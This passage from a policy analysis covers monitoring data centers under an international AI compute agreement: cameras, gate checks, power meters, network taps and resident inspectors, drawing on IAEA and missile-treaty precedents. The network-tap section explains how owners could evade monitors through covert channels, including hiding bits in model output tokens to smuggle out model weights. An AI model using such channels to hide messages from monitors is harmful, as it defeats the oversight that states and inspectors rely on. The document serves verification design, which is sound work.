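Cameras over the loading dock and the aisles would record racks arriving, crews laying cable and hardware leaving. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and perimeter controls if routine inspections are too infrequent to catch an owner moving chips and using them elsewhere. The method has a long history in nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors.

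A rack swap would be harder to interpret on camera than a delivery to an empty hall. New racks can have the same dimensions as the ones they replace, so the work could look like ordinary maintenance. Inspectors would have to compare the footage with the owner's repair records and check the serial numbers of the replacements. Cameras also cannot show what an untouched rack is computing.

How soon inspectors see the footage also matters. The IAEA says the cameras it installed in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal needed servicing every three months. If inspectors collected footage from a data center that rarely, an owner could start the 60-day expansion just after a service visit, and inspectors would discover it about a month after the last chip had left. Live transmission could alert inspectors on the first day of deliveries, but owners would be more reluctant to accept it.

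### Monitored gates

A gate monitor checks every vehicle that could carry accelerators into or out of a site. An expansion would require many such vehicles. The 100,000 chips in the 60-day example fill about 1,390 racks, which would take 139 lorries carrying ten racks each. Seven would arrive each day for three weeks, and all the hardware would have to pass the gate again when it left. Even the smaller expansion of 20,000 chips would need about 28 loads in each direction.

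Monitors would also need to know which deliveries were legitimate. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, lets inspectors watch the transfer, and forbids it until the agreement's technical body approves. Any delivery of AI chips without that approval would break the agreement. The draft also treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so an owner could not justify a departing load by calling it scrap.

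Monitoring at the gates would also record chips lent between declared sites, because the chips must leave one site and enter another. It would not detect a switch from serving users to training, since no hardware moves.

### Gates at missile plants

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's factory gates for almost 13 years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. American inspectors watched the Votkinsk plant in Russia, which had made banned SS-20 missiles, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The first Soviet team had 22 members and reached Utah on 2 July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Monitoring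 began three days later and continued day and night.

The inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile made at the same plant. They used an X-ray system called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the missile was still inside a railcar. According to another account on the Federation of American Scientists' website, Soviet officials accepted the system only after the two sides changed its equipment and procedures. The changes addressed Soviet concerns without preventing the measurements the treaty allowed.

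START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, extended the method. It provided for monitoring at Votkinsk, at Pavlograd in Ukraine and at Promontory, Utah, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* describes the checks. Monitors looked at the outside of a declared missile, measured it at points their escort chose, and could not inspect it further after that. If a vehicle supposedly held no missile, the escort had to satisfy the monitors of this.

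New START dropped the permanent monitoring post at Votkinsk. Inspectors instead tracked mobile missiles by their unique identifiers and checked them at their bases, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. This resembles a chip registry with occasional inspections.

The missile treaties show that rivals can tolerate foreign inspectors at a factory gate for years. But those inspectors were looking for a few very large objects leaving the factory. At a data center, they would have to look for thousands of much smaller objects entering or leaving, and servers fit in a van too small for a missile. A finished model on a disk would be even harder to intercept.

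Monitoring data centers this way would also take more people than monitoring the INF Treaty, which needed only two posts. Thirty inspectors at each of 200 data centers would total 6,000, about 15 times the earlier estimate for random visits. Keeping two people on duty at all times would take about ten per gate, for a total of 2,000. If only the 50 sites with room for a large expansion had permanent posts, 500 people would be enough.

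### Power meters

A meter on the electricity supply would easily detect a large expansion. Adding 20,000 H100s to a site with 10,000 would raise its demand from about 10 MW to 30 MW. Swapping chips within the same power limit might leave the total unchanged, and a meter on the grid connection would miss electricity from generators on the site. A switch from serving users to training might appear only in the pattern of power use. The power-based detector discussed earlier recognised that pattern in most tests, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a determined state. It would be easier if the owner briefly let inspectors see the code, because they could then match power readings to known workloads.

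### Network taps

A network tap copies or analyses the data passing through a cable. The design by Cankaya and colleagues puts taps on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. A gateway rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random values, the owner and the inspectors generate them jointly, so that neither side controls them. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
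2. A processor computes a hash of the data in the packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that they get nothing but hashes.
4. The owner stores the original data.
5. Inspectors later choose some hashes and ask for the data behind them. The owner sends the data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same results.

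The taps are meant to keep the results of an undeclared training run from leaving the site unnoticed, though they would not stop the run itself. If they worked, the owner could not complete the operation just by removing the extra accelerators, because the model would still be in a building that inspectors could search. However, the owner could carry the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues do not try to solve this problem and assume that someone else physically monitors the building.

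An owner could leak data even through the monitored links. A language model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and that variation could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs serving users at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A site with 10,000 GPUs would need about 46 days by the same calculation. Developers can reduce this leak by making a model's outputs exactly repeatable, which DeepSeek has reported doing in a large production model with little loss of speed.

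Baker and colleagues propose placing taps on the links between chips inside the cluster. These taps are better suited to detecting when declared chips are switched to training, because they would intercept the data that chips exchange during a training run. Some versions could work with existing hardware, but the strongest would need new equipment next to the chips. Researchers still have to show that they can use the intercepted data to confirm that a cluster ran only its declared work.

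A simpler approach is to make training impractical on chips meant to serve users. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users, but not the far larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this design would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. An owner could no longer switch a large site to training through software alone. Crews would have to install faster links, which would take days and be visible to any cameras.

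### Resident inspectors

Inspectors stationed at a site can respond to an alarm in minutes and walk through the halls at unexpected times. Some industries already accept on-site inspectors from their own governments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present, as Scher and colleagues point out. Their draft goes further for AI and would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically at the site for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

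A resident inspector would notice many racks being moved in or out but would need logs, taps or sensors to learn what the chips were computing. Residents may also become friendly with the staff or get used to small irregularities, so an inspectorate might want to rotate residents and send other inspectors without warning.

### The loss of monitoring in Iran

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows how much monitoring can depend on a host government's continued consent. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than its standard agreement required. This included cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts, a flow meter at a heavy-water plant and a device that continuously measured the uranium's enrichment level at the Natanz enrichment plant.

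| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States announces its withdrawal from the deal |
| February 2021 | Iran stops carrying out its commitments. The equipment keeps recording, but the data stay in Iran under seal |
| June 2021 | An incident at the Karaj centrifuge workshop damages cameras and destroys data |
| June 2022 | Iran has the IAEA's 27 extra cameras, the flow meter and the enrichment monitor removed |
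| June 2025 | Israel and the United States attack Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdraws its inspectors |
| November 2026 | Inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites |

The February 2021 arrangement was meant to let inspectors reconstruct the missing period later, if Iran returned to the deal and released the recordings. The incident at Karaj had already weakened that plan, because replacement cameras arrived only in December 2021 and the IAEA could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

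When Iran ordered the monitoring equipment out in June 2022, the IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall everything within three to four weeks. The equipment was not all reinstalled in that time, and in September 2025 the IAEA reported that it would never be able to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

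The attacks of June 2025 separately caused the IAEA to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which it would normally verify every month. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) reports that a year after the attacks, the agency could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location.

Little had improved by November 2026. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the attacks. They did not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran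 of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

If Iran readmits inspectors, they can measure the uranium it shows them and compare the result with their estimate from June 2025. But they have no reliable total for the centrifuges, because Iran could have made any number of them while nobody was recording. Similarly, after a gap in monitoring at a data center, inspectors could count the accelerators again but could not recover the record of what had been there or what the data center had computed.

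Iran's basic safeguards agreement did not require the 27 surveillance cameras, which made it easier for Iran to remove them. About 40 others stayed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). An AI agreement could make monitoring instruments part of its central obligations, so that removing one would be a violation. The owner could still remove them, but doing so would warn inspectors. The IAEA knew within a day that Iran had decided to remove the cameras, but it discovered the altered cascades at Fordow only through an unannounced visit seven months later.

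### AI proposals and what is ready

AI proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on people and how much on technology that does not yet exist.

| Proposal | Monitoring between visits | Usable now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Cameras on the chips and controls at the perimeter | Inspections and cameras | Secure location checks on chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Continuous on-site verification at every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents | Inspectors, cameras and switching chips off | Secure remote monitoring of chips |
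| Baker and colleagues | Six largely independent layers of evidence | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and sensors |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of all traffic into and out of a cluster | Most of the components | The complete device and exact replay of a model's outputs |

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of the four. Owners would have to update their chip registers at least every 90 days, but an owner could complete the 60-day expansion between two updates, so the draft depends on its transfer rules and constant monitoring. It would work the soonest, because inspectors could start with cameras and people on site, but it would also be the most intrusive. Plan A similarly relies on foreign auditors at data centers.

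Baker and colleagues want each of their six layers to eventually be able to verify compliance without the others, so that an owner would have to defeat all of them. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A temporary expansion would involve many drivers, electricians and engineers, any of whom might report it, but switching declared chips to training might involve only a few loyal employees.

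Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that secure location checks on chips were at least two years away. Those two years have passed. NVIDIA now offers location checks, but they serve US export controls, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. The 2025 draft estimates that remote monitoring that could withstand most tampering by states would take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips would then take another one to two years if governments already know where the chips are. Cankaya and colleagues want security specialists to try to break their full design, which nobody has tested.

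Few proposals give costs. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. The IAEA put the cost of its additional monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million. That budget covered a whole country and is less than 1% of the roughly $3 billion that 100,000 H100s cost in 2025. Salaries would probably be the largest expense at first, especially if every gate had permanent staff.

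### Secrets and security risks

Owners and governments have good reasons to resist constant monitoring. A camera in a hall could reveal a company's network design, and a tap could expose its data or models. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own agreement. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls it.

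Governments may also worry about physical attack. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in declared, consolidated chips being easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, because the threat could deter a violation. The country that owns the chips could see the declared sites as a list of targets. Inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June 2025, three days before the attacks on Iran began. Whether or not information from inspections played any part in the attacks, other governments may be more cautious about declaring their most valuable sites. In November 2026, Iran stressed to the IAEA that nobody should disclose or misuse information about its programme.

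Monitoring need not reveal as much as these concerns suggest. INF inspectors stayed outside the missile plants, and CargoScan measured only what they needed to recognise a banned missile. Gate monitors at a data center could check for accelerators without seeing the network or the software. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, inspectors receive hashes instead of data, and the owner can examine everything sent to them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at military and intelligence sites.

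Equipment from a rival could also contain a hidden fault that helps someone spy or cheat. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing that found no single technique that can rule out such tampering by a highly capable state. Their design does not need a processor that both sides trust, because each side can watch the other's equipment at work. Switches that turn chips off remotely are more dangerous, because a rival might misuse them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and the 2025 draft gives both the United States and China a veto.

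Continuous monitoring is best at detecting extra hardware. Monitored gates, power meters and seals on empty halls could catch a large expansion while revealing little beyond the site's size and power use, though some governments consider even those facts sensitive. A switch from serving users to training models is harder to verify without exposing the owner's data, because inspectors need evidence about what the chips are computing. Until researchers have tested methods that protect this data, governments could rely on slow network links to hinder training on chips that are not supposed to be used for it.

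### Visits that check the instruments

With continuous monitoring, inspectors would spend much of each visit checking that the instruments still work. They would examine seals, collect recordings, look for blind spots and compare the gate records with a new count of the chips. Some visits should remain unpredictable, so that an owner who had found a way around the cameras could not count on using it for two months.

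Inspectors would need far fewer visits if the instruments were reliable. Suppose the instruments have a 90% chance of exposing the 60-day expansion while it is under way, and four random visits a year have a 48% chance. If the two chances are independent, the combined chance is about 95%. Without instruments, inspectors would need 18 random visits a year to reach the same chance. The 90% is an assumption, and the chances would not be independent if an owner could hide the expansion from both the cameras and the inspectors, for example by using a room that neither covers.

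An unexplained gap in the record should trigger an inspection. The instruments would have to send regular signals that they are working, even if the recordings stayed on site, because inspectors might otherwise not discover a failure until months later. Inspectors would also have to arrive quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest that teams should be able to reach any monitored site from at least one international airport within 12 hours. Crews working at the rate in the 60-day example, 10,000 accelerators a day, could remove about 5,000 in that time, so most of a large expansion would still be there.

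Inspectors could not make an urgent visit for every broken camera. If 200 sites had 50 cameras each and every camera failed once in five years, there would be 2,000 failures a year, nearly as many as the 2,800 random visits in the earlier estimate. Overlapping cameras would make most of these urgent visits unnecessary. If two cameras covered each area and repairs took a week, both would be out at once by chance only about eight times a year across all sites. A power cut that disabled every camera in a hall would be more suspicious, and independent power supplies would make it rarer.

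The length of a gap in monitoring limits what an owner could do during it. At the pace assumed earlier, an owner could use an unmonitored week to bring in chips, complete a run of about 10^24 FLOP and remove the chips. An owner who switched 10,000 declared chips to training could complete about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time. Gaps could therefore last only a few days under an agreement with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but several weeks under one with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

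Governments would still argue about whether a particular gap had an innocent cause. Under the INF Treaty, a joint body called the Special Verification Commission handled such disputes. It began meeting in Geneva in June 1988, shortly before the first gate inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists, problems at the two monitored plants were among its main topics for the first 18 months.
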